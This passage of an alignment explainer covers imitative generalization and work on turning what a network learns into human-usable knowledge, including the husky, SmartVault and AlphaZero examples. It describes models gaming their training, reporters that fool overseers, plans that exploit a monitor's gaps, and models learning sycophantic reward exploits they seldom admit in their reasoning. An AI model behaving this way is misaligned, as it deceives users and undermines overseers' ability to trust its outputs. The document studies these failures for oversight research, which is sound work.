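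The study can't show that gradient descent learns things more efficiently than people can, since reviewers could presumably have followed most of this code if they'd had time. It is more relevant to why a budget is needed at all. When careful human review would have slowed the work down, the company let more changes through without it and relied on automated reviewers. A method for strengthening overseers would face the same pressure, and reviewers' time might run out before computation does. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

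## Imitative generalization, a search for the knowledge that helps people predict best

AI-assisted science runs out of resources because people have to work out each fact, with help, before an overseer can use it. Imitative generalization skips this step by having a computer search for a body of knowledge that people find plausible and that lets them predict the training data as well as possible. People then take this knowledge as given when they answer new questions. Paul Christiano proposed the method in 2020 as "learning the prior", and Beth Barnes explained a simplified version in 2021 under its present name.

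### From a person's forecasts to a search

Suppose a planning office has a set D of thousands of forecasting questions from the last few years, each question *x* paired with its answer *y*. The office wants forecasts for D′, a set of unanswered questions about the years ahead.

If both sets are small, the office doesn't need machine learning. It can pay someone to study D and then forecast everything in D′. If only D′ is too large for this, the person can forecast a random sample of it, and a neural network can learn to imitate those forecasts and fill in the rest. The person has already accounted for how the future differs from the past, so the network only has to handle cases of the same kind as those it trained on. Researchers call such data IID, for "independent and identically distributed", and neural networks are most reliable on it.

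The hard case is the one where D has billions of items and nobody could study them all. Here the person gets some background material instead, which Christiano calls *z*. It might be a few pages of rules for extrapolating trends, assumptions about the economy, and estimates such as how many people a patient with a certain disease infects. Two human judgements determine which pages are best:

- The human prior, Prior(*z*), is how probable a person finds *z* before seeing any of D.
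- The human likelihood, P(*y* | *x*, *z*), is the probability the person would give to answer *y* to question *x* if they took *z* as given.

The best background material, *z*\*, is the *z* that maximizes

log Prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*), where the sum runs over every pair (*x*, *y*) in D.

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. If the items in D are independent given *z*, then *z*\* is the *z* that the person would consider most probable after updating on all of D, but the person never has to think about more than one item at a time. The full procedure has five steps.

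1. People judge how plausible various candidates for *z* are, and a model learns to imitate their judgements. Hardly anyone can put a number on a long text, so in practice people would compare two candidates and pick the more plausible one.
2. People take a candidate as given and judge how likely various answers are to questions from D. A second model learns to imitate these judgements.
3. A search uses the two models to score candidates and looks for *z*\*. When it reaches new kinds of candidates, people judge some of those as well, and both models train on the new judgements.
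4. People take *z*\* as given and answer a random sample of the questions in D′.
5. A third model learns to imitate these answers and then answers the rest of D′.

Trainers reward the second model for matching what a person would answer with the help of *z*, not for matching the true answers in D, so memorizing facts about D would only make it worse. Anything the system learns from the data has to go into *z*, where people can see it.

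This is the main difference from ordinary machine learning, in which the network's inductive bias determines how it generalizes from D to D′. Imitative generalization relies instead on what people find plausible. Barnes told Filan that there is little reason to trust the network's bias. It might favour a model that reasons about its own training and how to score well over one that simply models the world. Any mistakes in the data make this worse, because the first kind of model would reproduce them and so outscore the second. The human simulator gains from mistaken labels in the same way.

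### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The labelers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no reference book. They have D, a set of photographs labeled by breed, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. In D′, which is unlabeled, some of the huskies are on grass. A network trained on D could easily learn to label any picture whose lower half is mostly white as a husky, and it would then mislabel the huskies on grass.

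With imitative generalization, *z* is a written guide to the breeds. One possible guide describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and another describes it as a picture with many white pixels at the bottom. If people using either guide do equally well on D, the sums in the two scores are equal and the scores differ only in the prior. People who have never heard of huskies still expect the name of a breed to depend on the dog and not on the ground. If they give the first guide a prior of 0.01 and the second a prior of 0.000001, the first is 10,000 times as probable, no matter how many photographs there are. People then use the first guide to label a sample of D′, including some huskies on grass, and the third model learns from those labels.

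The guides may not fit equally well, though. Someone with the first guide might hesitate between huskies and other wolf-like breeds and give the right label a probability of only 0.95. The white pixels might be a clearer sign, so someone with the second guide might give it 0.99. The table shows the two scores in natural logarithms, counting only the photographs of huskies. The method picks the guide with the higher score, which is the one closer to zero.

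| Husky photographs in D | Fluffy, wolf-like dog | White pixels below |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −7.17 | −14.32 |
| 200 | −14.86 | −15.83 |
| 223 | −16.04 | −16.06 |
| 224 | −16.09 | −16.07 |
| 1,000 | −55.90 | −23.87 |

The prior gives the sensible guide a head start of ln(10,000), or about 9.21. Each photograph then gives the other guide ln(0.99 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.041, so it overtakes the sensible guide at the 224th photograph. This happens because white pixels are the better clue in D, and enough data will outweigh any fixed prior that isn't zero.

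A better sensible guide protects people from the strange one. Suppose a third guide adds the shape of the ears and tail, so that people no longer confuse huskies with other breeds. It makes more claims, so people might give it a prior of only 0.001, but its likelihood is 0.99 per photograph. It becomes more probable than the first guide at the 56th photograph and remains 1,000 times as probable as the white-pixel guide however many photographs are added. So the method depends on the search finding a plausible guide that fits the data about as well as the best implausible one. If no such guide exists, or the search can't find it, the white-pixel guide will become the most probable once D is large enough.

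These examples treat *z* as a single hypothesis, but Barnes told Filan that it should be a distribution over hypotheses. For the disease, *z* might give equal probability to every value between two and three for the number of people each patient infects. The first term of the objective then penalizes *z* for moving away from the person's original beliefs. This distance is usually measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. If the second term averages the log likelihood over the hypotheses in *z*, the best *z* is exactly what the person would believe after a correct Bayesian update. If the first two guides were the only hypotheses, after 200 photographs *z* would give the fluffy-dog rule 72% probability and the white-pixel rule 28%. Someone using this *z* would still think a husky on grass was probably a husky. After 1,000 photographs,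 *z* would give the fluffy-dog rule almost no probability, so using a distribution makes the shift to the white-pixel rule gradual but doesn't prevent it.

### What *z* could be made of

If *z* were a few pages of text, people using it would make only human-level forecasts, and worse ones than someone who had spent years practising on D. To compete with a neural network, *z* has to hold everything the network could have learned. Computers must also be able to search for *z*, and people must be able to use it.

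Text is easy to read, but searching over possible texts is hard because gradient descent works by tiny adjustments and can't change a word by a tiny amount. One suggestion is to have people show how they would revise a guide to make it more plausible or a better fit to the data, then guide the search with a model that could learn to imitate those revisions. Text also records some kinds of knowledge poorly. Most people learn to recognize a breed faster from pictures than from a description, so a guide would probably need diagrams. Barnes told Filan that writing down everything AlphaFold knows would be "horribly inefficient", and that people would have no idea what was going on.

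Another option is for *z* to be a neural network with notes attached. The search adjusts the network's numbers and the notes together, so that people find the combination plausible and can make good predictions by assuming the notes are correct. For example, the notes might mark one part of the network as a detector for fur, another as a detector for pointed ears, and a third as the husky detector that these feed into. *z* can then leave some things unexplained. A blind person with a purely written guide would have to calculate where the edges in a photograph are, pixel by pixel. With an annotated network, they could run it, read that it had found fur, pointed ears and a tail, and conclude that the animal was a husky. The search could also start from a network already trained on D, which has useful detectors in it.

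The notes might be false. Some false notes lower the score, because a person who relied on an "ear detector" that really responded to boats would label dogs badly. But a note that marks a snow detector as the husky detector doesn't lower the score, since a snow detector works perfectly on D. People would have to notice that the supposed husky detector uses no input from the parts for fur, ears or tail, and give that combination a low prior. This is feasible for dogs, where people know roughly what the structure should be, but it would be much harder for proteins.

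A third possibility is that nobody writes *z* out in full. Another model produces whichever piece someone asks for, such as the billionth word of a text trillions of words long. Christiano doubted that a flat text would work and preferred a tree, in which each idea breaks down into slightly simpler ones until a person can read them. If every idea had ten parts, 12 levels would give a trillion passages at the bottom, but a reader could follow one branch in only 12 steps.

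A *z* of that size might contain a passage that affects answers only in D′, where nothing has tested it. Such a passage makes *z* less probable without improving the fit on D, so the best-scoring *z* leaves it out, provided that whoever judges the prior finds it.

Christiano later moved away from the idea of a *z* much larger than the network, partly because of the obfuscated arguments problem. The network's weights already condense what it learned from D, so he expected *z* to be about as large as the network and to look much like it. Irving also thought this was likely. The annotated network is the closest of the three options to what they describe.

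### Why people need debate or amplification to use it

Nobody could read a *z* the size of a library, let alone use all of it to label a photograph. Two AI debaters could instead argue about the right label, assuming everything in *z* is true, with each quoting the few passages that matter. They could argue about the prior in the same way, with one debater pointing to the passages that make *z* less believable. Amplification would split the same work into many small questions. The method therefore inherits the difficulties of whichever technique it uses, and the task is slightly harder than usual because the technique has to produce sensible priors as well as correct answers.

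Imitative generalization, in turn, gives debate a way to settle disputes about rules of thumb that rest only on past data. Barnes gave Filan the example of two debaters who disagree about how to approach a physics problem. One claims that, in its experience, starting from the conservation of energy gives the right answer more often than starting from the forces. The other claims the opposite. Imitative generalization goes through the data once, in advance, and puts the result in *z*. The debaters can then end the debate by looking up what *z* implies about the two approaches.

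### Reading the network instead of running it

Barnes compares the method with Chris Olah's idea of microscope AI, in which developers would train a network, use interpretability tools to look at what it had learned about the world, and then apply that knowledge themselves without using the network itself. This is safer because people never deploy anything that resembles an agent, and because they can inspect each piece of knowledge before relying on it and discard the pieces that look wrong.

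Microscope AI trains a network first and interprets it afterwards, whereas imitative generalization searches directly among things people can interpret. The two methods are nearly the same when imitative generalization searches over annotated networks, but it also tests whether an interpretation is right by checking whether it leads people to correct answers on D. Both methods require that what a network knows can be put in a form people understand, and nobody has shown that this is possible for large networks.

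The comparison also explains part of the method's appeal to Christiano and colleagues. Christiano had started from a case in which gradient descent produces a capable system with its own goals, which is more ominous than the vault case. Approaches based on imitative generalization would try to learn what such an agent knows instead of training the agent itself.

### Labelling the thefts that science leaves out

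In the SmartVault, each question *x* in D is the first part of a video together with the actions the vault took, and the answer *y* is the rest of the video. Christiano and colleagues treat *z* as a change to the overseer's Bayes net. A model learns to predict what a person with AI assistants would forecast after adopting a given change. The search looks for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. It may use as much computation as training the predictor would have taken without any safety method.

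In the earlier example of a limited budget, the overseer didn't have the resources to get an explanation of how 10,000 weak electrical signals can freeze the camera's picture. Imitative generalization doesn't need that explanation. If a *z* that links those signals to a frozen picture improves people's predictions of the video and doesn't seem absurd, the search can select it, and people can adopt it without knowing why it is true.

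An operator who has adopted this *z* can freeze the picture on purpose, have someone remove the diamond, and label the result "gone". The direct translator gets this right as long as the predictor has tracked what happened. The bad reporter from the previous counterexample doesn't model the signals, so it answers that the diamond is safe and is marked wrong. In practice the operator would also have AI assistants, since *z* might be too large for one person to work through in a reasonable time.

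The vault example has a step that the husky example doesn't. The guide to dogs helped people with the same kind of question that the search had scored it on. In the vault, the search scores *z* on videos, and people then use it to answer questions about the diamond. This works if *z* adds to people's existing concepts, but the best *z* might replace them, which is the counterexample that ARC found most serious. A reporter could also learn to simulate an overseer who has adopted *z*, and training would then need some further preference for the direct translator.

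Christiano and colleagues mention a variant in which debaters propose whole models of the world, and the judge tests each proposal against the training set. This would be an unusual debate, because a single proposal might be as large as the debater that made it. They describe imitative generalization as even more speculative than debate and amplification, and more likely to run into serious difficulties.

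### Whether anyone could find the best *z*

This method seems to require a harder search than fitting a network to D. Good candidates for *z* may be rarer than good network parameters. The model of human judgement has to work for many candidates instead of one, and it has to keep learning as the search proceeds. If all this takes much more computation than ordinary training, the method isn't competitive and offers no advantage over the AI-assisted science it was meant to replace.

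These problems have partial answers. The model of human judgement needs to be accurate only for candidates close to the current one, which may not be much harder than learning to predict D directly. If people supply the revisions, the search has fewer options to consider at each step. Christiano thought it was good news whenever a philosophical difficulty turned into a technical one, though he acknowledged that one of the technical problems might prove fatal. Barnes was more guarded, telling Filan in April 2021 that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work. She said they could describe versions that would do the right thing but were completely impractical, and making them practical might stop them from doing so. Researchers have since built working systems that resemble parts of the method.

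Barnes also described a *z* that would defeat the purpose. It consists of a large neural network and an instruction to copy its answers. People who follow it do extremely well on D, but they must again trust a network's behaviour on D′. She suggested that the human prior should penalise this *z* enough to rank it below any *z* that reveals some of the network's structure.

The husky arithmetic suggests that the prior can't do this alone. Suppose that copying the network improves the log likelihood by only 0.01 per item compared with the best guide people can understand. Over a million items this adds up to 10,000, so the copying instruction's prior probability would have to be lower than the guide's by a factor of about 10^4,343. Nobody holds beliefs that extreme, and it would be strange to hold them about a network that is clearly good at predicting D. Trainers could ban such instructions,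 but a network annotated with notes that explain very little is almost the same thing. Penalizing every part that nobody understands might work better than a ban. But the penalty would have to grow with the amount of data, and it would then reflect a wish for understandable answers more than a belief about what is true.

In imitative generalization, *z* is judged only by the predictions people make using it. An alternative that might seem simpler is to train a predictor to explain each forecast, and to penalize explanations that sound fishy. But nothing would tie the explanation to how the predictor reached its forecast, so a good explanation wouldn't indicate how the predictor would behave on D′.

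### Judging how probable a library is

People are bad at judging how likely even simple claims are, which is one of the reasons they do science. The usual reply is that science mostly supplies data, which affects the likelihood rather than the prior. Scientists still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit the data, and they tend to prefer simpler ones. An overseer with AI assistants can also put more thought into the prior than any one person could. If the overseer concluded that the network's own bias gave a better prior for some subject, they could use it there. This reply is reasonable, since nobody has offered a better source of priors, but it doesn't show that the best available prior is good enough.

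A large *z* is much harder to judge because it combines so many claims. Suppose a *z* makes 1,000 claims and a person thinks each is 99% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.00004. If they all restate the same claim, the chance is 0.99. The person has to judge where the probability lies between these two figures, which depends on how the claims are related.

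*Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) examines this difficulty for a *z* that a generative model writes on request. Irving tentatively claims that the method has trouble assigning joint probabilities to similar statements. He imagines a chain of sentences in which each means almost the same thing as the one before. The first describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, the second rewords the comparison with a wolf, and the third replaces "large" with "big". After many such steps, the chain reaches an unrelated sentence about the colour of ripe tomatoes.

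The chain rules out two shortcuts. A judge can't assume that each statement depends on at most five others, because the model can always produce a sixth paraphrase. The judge also can't sort the statements into separate groups and multiply the groups' probabilities, because the chain has no point where one subject stops and the next begins.

Irving also considered estimating the probability of the whole from the probabilities of small groups of statements, which are all that a person can hold in mind. This doesn't work in general. Suppose the vault has two guards, and each is on duty half the time, independently of the other. Compare two sets of claims about tonight:

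- The first guard is on duty, the second guard is on duty, and exactly one guard is on duty.
- The first guard is on duty, the second guard is on duty, and either both are on duty or neither is.

In both sets, each claim has a probability of 1/2, and any two claims are both true with probability 1/4. But the first three claims cannot all be true, while the second three are all true with probability 1/4. A judge who could think about only two claims at a time would be unable to tell the sets apart, and a dishonest debater could cite the pairs as evidence that the first three claims could all be true.

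The honest debater can answer this in one sentence by pointing out the contradiction. Sometimes a short answer exists even when the contradiction involves many claims. Suppose a building has 99 guards. There is a separate claim for each guard that he is on duty, and a 100th claim that the number of guards on duty is even. Any 99 of these claims are consistent, but the honest debater can expose the contradiction by counting the guards. It is still an open question whether every misleading argument of this kind has a short rebuttal, or whether developers could at least restrict *z* to forms in which every such argument has one.

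The search only requires a judgment of whether a change makes *z* more or less plausible, not a full probability for *z*. People may be able to make that judgment for a single revised sentence. But the revision's effect can depend on distant passages in *z* that the judge hasn't seen, so comparing candidates only partly solves the problem.

*Learning the smooth prior* also set out to argue that the best version of the method may turn into debate with cross-examination. Once a model produces *z* in response to questions, consulting it looks much like questioning a saved copy of a debater. By the end of the document, however, Irving no longer quite believed the claim. One remaining difference is that *z* is the same for every question and the search has scored it on all of D, whereas a debater's answers only have to satisfy the judge in the current debate.

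### Rare failures on familiar questions

In the last step, a network imitates people's answers on a random sample of D′ and then answers the rest. Because the sample is random, the network's average performance should be about the same on both sets of questions. But it can perform well on average and still give a catastrophic answer on rare occasions. Suppose the network trains on 10,000 answers, then answers 100,000 more questions, and has learned to give a catastrophic answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 on each question. There is a 90% chance that it gives no catastrophic answers during training and a 63% chance that it gives at least one afterwards.

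Christiano accepts this and considers it a separate problem that calls for something like adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail. Imitative generalization is supposed to let people recognize a failure, because with *z*\* they can check any answer they choose. Otherwise they might not know the right answer to any of the hard questions in D′, so they couldn't tell a good network from a bad one even on average.

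The two models that guide the search are also ordinary networks, so they have the same weakness. One of them might imitate people faithfully on every candidate that people check but still give a high score to a *z* that no person would accept. People can judge *z*\* themselves before adopting it, but this safeguard is weaker when *z*\* is too large to read.

The assumption that the questions come from one source may also fail. The world changes between the day people label their sample and the day the network answers its last question, and a network that could infer the date might behave differently after a certain point. Even without such change, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, would fool the final network as easily as any other image classifier. This hardly matters for photographs of dogs, but the vault's AI searches through thousands of plans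 for one that gets a good rating, and a plan that makes the final network answer wrongly would get one.

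## Putting what a model has learned into words and lessons people can use

Nobody seems to have published a full test of imitative generalization. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions it as a possible way around the limits of human oversight, but cites only the original proposals by Christiano and Barnes. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes a related experiment. A commenter on that work called imitative generalization promising in theory but underspecified, and knew of no empirical work on it.

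Existing systems carry out parts of the method. Several search for sentences that fit a dataset, but language models rather than people apply those sentences. In a chess study, people learned from a network, but nobody searched for the lessons that would most improve their predictions.

### A statistical model whose parameters are sentences

Searching over text is difficult, so *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient descent to adjust numbers and then has a language model put the result into words.

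Their models use predicates, which are short statements such as "discusses the U.S. election" that are true or false of a given text. Each predicate has a weight. To find a text's relative probability, the program adds up the weights of the predicates that are true of it and raises *e* to the power of the sum. Suppose "is in English" has a weight of −5, "is sports-related" has a weight of 3, and there are four texts, one for each combination of language and topic. The foreign-language text about sports gets a probability of 94.6%, and the other foreign-language text gets 4.7%. The English text about sports gets 0.6%, and the other English text gets 0.03%.

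When the task is to sort texts into groups, each group has one predicate, and all the texts that fit it are equally probable. In a collection of 2,048 texts, a text that fits no predicate gets a probability of 1/2,048. If a predicate is true of 128 texts, each of them gets 1/128, or 16 times as much. On its own, this predicate improves the total log likelihood by 128 × ln(16), or about 355. A predicate true of 512 texts improves it by 512 × ln(4), or about 710, and one true of every text doesn't improve it at all. The best predicates cover many texts, but not nearly all of them.

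The search for a set of predicates goes like this:

1. A neural network converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The program picks a few texts at random and uses their embeddings as the first group centres.
2. The program assigns each text to the centre that makes it most probable, then moves the centres by gradient descent to improve the fit. It repeats this several times.
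3. For each centre, the program sorts a sample of texts from least to most similar and gives the sorted list to a language model. The language model suggests predicates that would explain which texts come near the end.
4. Another language model checks which texts each suggestion is true of. The program keeps the five suggestions that best match the similarity scores and starts with the top one.
5. The program finds the predicate that contributes least to the fit, replaces it with a numerical centre, improves that centre by gradient descent, and turns it back into words. From the new suggestions it picks the one that fits the data best. It does this ten times.

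Zhong and colleagues tested the method on text collections where they already knew the right predicates. They matched each known predicate with a learned one and calculated an F1 score for how well the two agreed. They tried the method on sorting texts into groups, tracking how a stream of texts changes over time, and explaining what distinguishes 20 classes of news articles.

| Method | Sorting into groups | Changes over time | Classes of articles |
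|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model for predicates directly | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Full method without step 5 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Full method without the numerical centres | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The first row is the most relevant to an overseer. A language model that reads samples of the data and suggests what they have in common does much worse than one that explains a pattern gradient descent has already found. Shuffling the stream of texts lowered the score for changes over time from 0.64 to 0.47, so the method had also been using information that no single text contains.

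Restricting the parameters to sentences caused little loss of accuracy here. Zhong and colleagues found that their method matched or beat K-means, a standard technique that describes each group only by a list of numbers. It also slightly outperformed an earlier method designed for groups with explanations, which scored 0.62. But K-means is a weak baseline compared with a large neural network, and people had written all the predicates the method was supposed to find. The tests therefore can't show how much accuracy would be lost on a pattern that has no short description.

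Some of the learned predicates also differed from the ones people had used. In a collection of encyclopedia articles, "sports" matched the known category of athletes almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. But the method used one predicate, "a specific species of plant or animal", for two categories that people had separated, and its closest match for artists was "music", which scored only 0.37. These predicates divide an encyclopedia sensibly, but they are a poor way to tell whether an article is about an artist.

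The method has no human prior. It scores predicates only on how well they fit the data, so a predicate about snow would score as well as one about fur if every husky stood on snow. The language model probably suggests few absurd predicates, which gives the search a weak, informal prior, but nobody checks it.

Zhong and colleagues applied the program to questions that users had put to two chatbots, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus, and to the users' votes for the better answer. According to its output, Llama did better on open-ended or thought-provoking questions and worse on technical questions and those containing code. People could check this claim, and those who ran the voting site had reached much the same conclusion by reading the data themselves.

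In 2025, Rajiv Movva and colleagues took a similar approach using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected the features that best predicted an outcome, such as which of two headlines drew more readers, and had a language model describe each one in a sentence. On real datasets, this produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods did.

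### When the whole model is a page of instructions

*Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) drops the formula and makes the entire model a piece of text. One language model answers questions by following the text, and another rewrites the text based on the mistakes. The finished text typically describes the pattern in the data. People can also add what they already know about the problem, which is one of the method's main attractions. This brings in human beliefs, but it differs from a human prior because nobody has to judge how plausible the final text is.

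*GEPA* (2025) compared storing what a model learns in written instructions with ordinary training, which stores it in the network's weights. In its method, a language model describes what went right and wrong in a series of attempts and revises the instructions accordingly. Over six tasks, the method did 6% better on average than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the weights, and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts.

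This is encouraging, but the instructions only had to direct a language model that had already learned a great deal, so they didn't have to contain everything it needed for the task. The results don't show that a readable text could hold what a network learns from billions of examples.

Biddulph and Carroll applied GEPA to a problem closer to ELK. They wanted to know what strategies a flawed reward teaches, and whether those strategies would be readable if the model had to learn them as text. They built three settings:

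- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following the hint.
- In conversations about false or speculative ideas, the model earned reward for agreeing with users who had trusted its earlier advice, but not with sceptical ones.
- In a word game, the model had to criticize its own answers, and admitting a flaw could lower its score.

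The prompts that made models exploit these rewards usually described the exploit in plain English. In the second setting, one prompt began with instructions to look through the user's past conversations. The model was to treat the user's suspicions as a delusion if the user had consulted professionals or checked facts, and to confirm them if the user had acted on advice without checking it. Models that learned exploits through reinforcement learning described them less consistently in their written reasoning, and very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

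Because the strategy was written in the prompt, it could be edited out. The researchers had a language model delete the parts describing exploits, and the models then generally exploited the reward less and did better at the real task. A person could do this editing too, since each training run produces only one prompt. Human review would act something like a human prior, because a reader can reject instructions that seem wrong, just as Barnes's labellers would reject a guide that identifies huskies by white pixels. But the reader rejects instructions only after the search has finished, so the search itself doesn't select for the best text that people would accept.

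In two of the experiment's three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Some of what the weights had learned may have been hard to put into words, although Biddulph and Carroll think better methods could close much of the gap. Showing GEPA examples of a trained model's behaviour narrowed the gap, even when the examples left out the model's reasoning. This use of examples is the part of the study most relevant to ELK, because it starts with a model that has already learned something and tries to put that knowledge into text.

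Text can also omit whatever its reader would do anyway. In an early version of the word game, the model often failed to criticize its answers even before training, so this exploit didn't have to be mentioned in a prompt. Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the original instructions before it appeared in the optimized ones. In imitative generalization, people are supposed to apply *z*, so *z* can leave out their own habits and assumptions. When a language model applies *z*, it can leave out whatever that model already knows or does, which is what people were trying to find out.

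Sometimes the words had effects that a reader wouldn't expect. In a few cases, the editing removed the main description of an exploit but left phrases that still encouraged it indirectly. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could spot most of these. But such phrases would be a serious problem in a *z* the size of a library, because people would judge the text by what it means to them while a model responded to something else in it.

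### Lessons for four grandmasters

Teaching people directly avoids this problem because the people who learn the lesson are the ones who use it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Their work is an example of microscope AI using AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

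The researchers didn't know in advance which concepts they were looking for. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, guided by its network. The researchers compared the continuations it preferred with those it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity along which positions from the preferred continuations scored higher. They favoured directions that used as few of the network's numbers as possible. Each direction was a candidate concept with no name or description, but the researchers could use it to score any chess position.

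A direction like this might be meaningless, or it might be something every strong player already knows, so the researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept could be taught, they used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. The student practised copying the full version's moves in positions that scored highly for the concept, then faced new positions of the same kind. They kept the concept only if this practice helped more than practice on unrelated positions.

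To find out whether a concept was new, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on games between strong human players. They found the main directions in which the activity varied for each set of games, then tried to rebuild the concept from each set of directions. They counted the concept as new if the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately. Such concepts plausibly exist, since Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that the deeper layers of another strong chess network match human concepts less well than its early layers do.

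The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that the teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000.

Four grandmasters then took a three-stage test. They first solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, which gave the researchers a baseline. Next they saw puzzles along with the moves AlphaZero would play. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words, so the players had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common.

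All four grandmasters did better after the lessons. That is remarkable for players who were already among the best in the world, but it is weak evidence about how much they learned from the concepts. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved 1 time in 16. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who spent the same time on other AlphaZero puzzles, so we can't tell whether the players learned particular concepts or just got used to the puzzles or to AlphaZero's general style. A larger study could teach each player half of the concepts and test every player on all of them. If the lessons worked as intended, players would improve more on the concepts they had been taught.

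Success in this test meant choosing the same move as AlphaZero. An overseer needs something similar for labelling, since the direct translator's answers also depend on what the predictor believes, including its mistakes. But the chess lessons and the test were both about which move to play. An overseer who learned to predict the camera's next picture would still have to work out what had happened to the diamond.

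The study also suggests that *z* needn't be text. A grandmaster can pick up an idea from a dozen examples and use it without being able to describe it, much as people learn to recognize a breed of dog. The vault's operator might similarly learn to recognize when a pattern of electrical signals was about to freeze the camera's picture. But nobody can read an intuition and judge whether it is plausible before relying on it, so other people would have to trust the operator's judgement or take the same lessons.

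### New words for a model's concepts

If a concept is useful but has no name, people can coin one. In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that existing human vocabulary isn't enough for understanding AI systems, and that people and models need new words for concepts that only one side has.

Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. Every word in the vocabulary has an embedding, and training adjusts only the new word's embedding until the model responds to the word in the way a set of examples illustrates. The rest of the network doesn't change, so the new word has to draw on something the network can already do. In their first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of a model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

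A follow-up later that year, with Oyvind Tafjord, added words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. The researchers then asked the model what each new word meant. Its definition might be fluent but wrong, so they checked it by replacing the word with the definition in a prompt. If the model's behaviour changed in the same way, the definition had captured at least some of what the word did.

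This check is useful well beyond new words, because it tests an explanation by what happens when someone uses it. Imitative generalization judges *z* in the same way. But in this check the user is the model itself, and a definition that works for a model may not inform a person. The researchers found some "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that people see as unrelated to the concept but that affect the model in much the same way as the new word. A definition made up of such words would pass the check and teach people nothing.

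The method also needs examples of the concept before training starts. These are easy to collect for flattery, which people already understand, but not for a trick with the camera that no one has noticed. Combining the two approaches might get around this. Researchers could find an unnamed direction, as in the AlphaZero work, and then use the positions or texts that score highest on it as examples for a new word. People would still have to learn what the word meant, but having it would let them ask about the concept.

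### A blood test that doesn't need the model

Science offers a better check than chess or chatbots, because people can test a finding by observing the world. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and its partner Prima Mente described what they had learned from a model trained on DNA fragments that circulate in the blood. The model could help distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from those without it. When the researchers examined what the model relied on, they found that fragment length was important, and they presented it as a new kind of marker for the disease.

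Someone who doubts this claim can test it without understanding the model or trusting the people who studied it. They can measure the fragments in blood from new patients and see whether the lengths differ. The model could have picked up on the wrong thing, because the way a laboratory stores and processes blood can also affect the lengths of DNA fragments. If most of the patients with Alzheimer's came from one clinic, the marker might reflect how their blood was handled rather than the disease, like the snow in the photographs of huskies. Samples from other clinics would help to check this.

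The overseer of the vault could treat some claims in the same way. If a network has learned that a certain signal pattern freezes the picture, someone can produce that pattern with a spare camera and watch what happens. A short, testable statement is more useful here than a long explanation. But fragment length is a very convenient discovery because it is a single quantity that biologists already know how to measure. We can learn little from it about what people would do with a prediction that depended on 10,000 weak signals.

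### What doesn't survive the translation

The teachability filter suits a study with four grandmasters, whose time is scarce, but it selects the part of the network's knowledge that causes an overseer the least difficulty. The 97.6% of candidates it removed probably included many meaningless directions. They may also have included real knowledge that takes far more examples to learn or only helps in combination with other knowledge, and failing the test doesn't show which candidates are which. A concept that passes may still be impossible for a person to learn, because the student that found it easy was another version of AlphaZero.

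Researchers can estimate what has been lost by comparing how well people do after the lessons with how well the network does. The four grandmasters would still lose to AlphaZero, even after their lessons. In the experiments with prompts, the difference in reward between the best prompt and reinforcement learning gives a similar estimate. A commenter suggested to Biddulph and Carroll that researchers could also compare the internal activity of a model following the prompt with that of the trained model, then use interpretability tools to describe the difference. Biddulph wanted to try this but wasn't sure how it would work.

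A small difference in performance between people and the predictor may not be reassuring. Suppose thieves come on 1 night in 100, and the lessons teach people everything the predictor knows except how to recognize a theft. People would still forecast the other 99 nights as well as the predictor does, so their average accuracy would be nearly as high, but they would lack the knowledge needed for every case the overseer cares about. The vault's search for well-rated plans would also favour plans that exploit this gap.

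Irving raised a more general doubt in a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a detailed review of Christiano's proposal. Some of what a network has learned is statistical, and he didn't see how anyone could communicate that to people without a simplifying assumption. For example, a guide might treat signals as independent because nobody can keep track of how they all interact. He saw two ways to stay safe despite this. The simplified account might be close enough to what the model has learned that the difference falls within the safety margin. Otherwise, developers would have to restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret, which Irving thought would take something like a solution to ELK.

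## When the best world model has no place for the overseer's concepts

Christiano and colleagues hoped that the body of knowledge *z* found by imitative generalization would add to what people already believed, for instance by improving their model of transistors without changing their concepts of "diamond" and "robber". But the search scores *z* on forecasts of the video, and these can be excellent even if *z* has no variable for diamonds.

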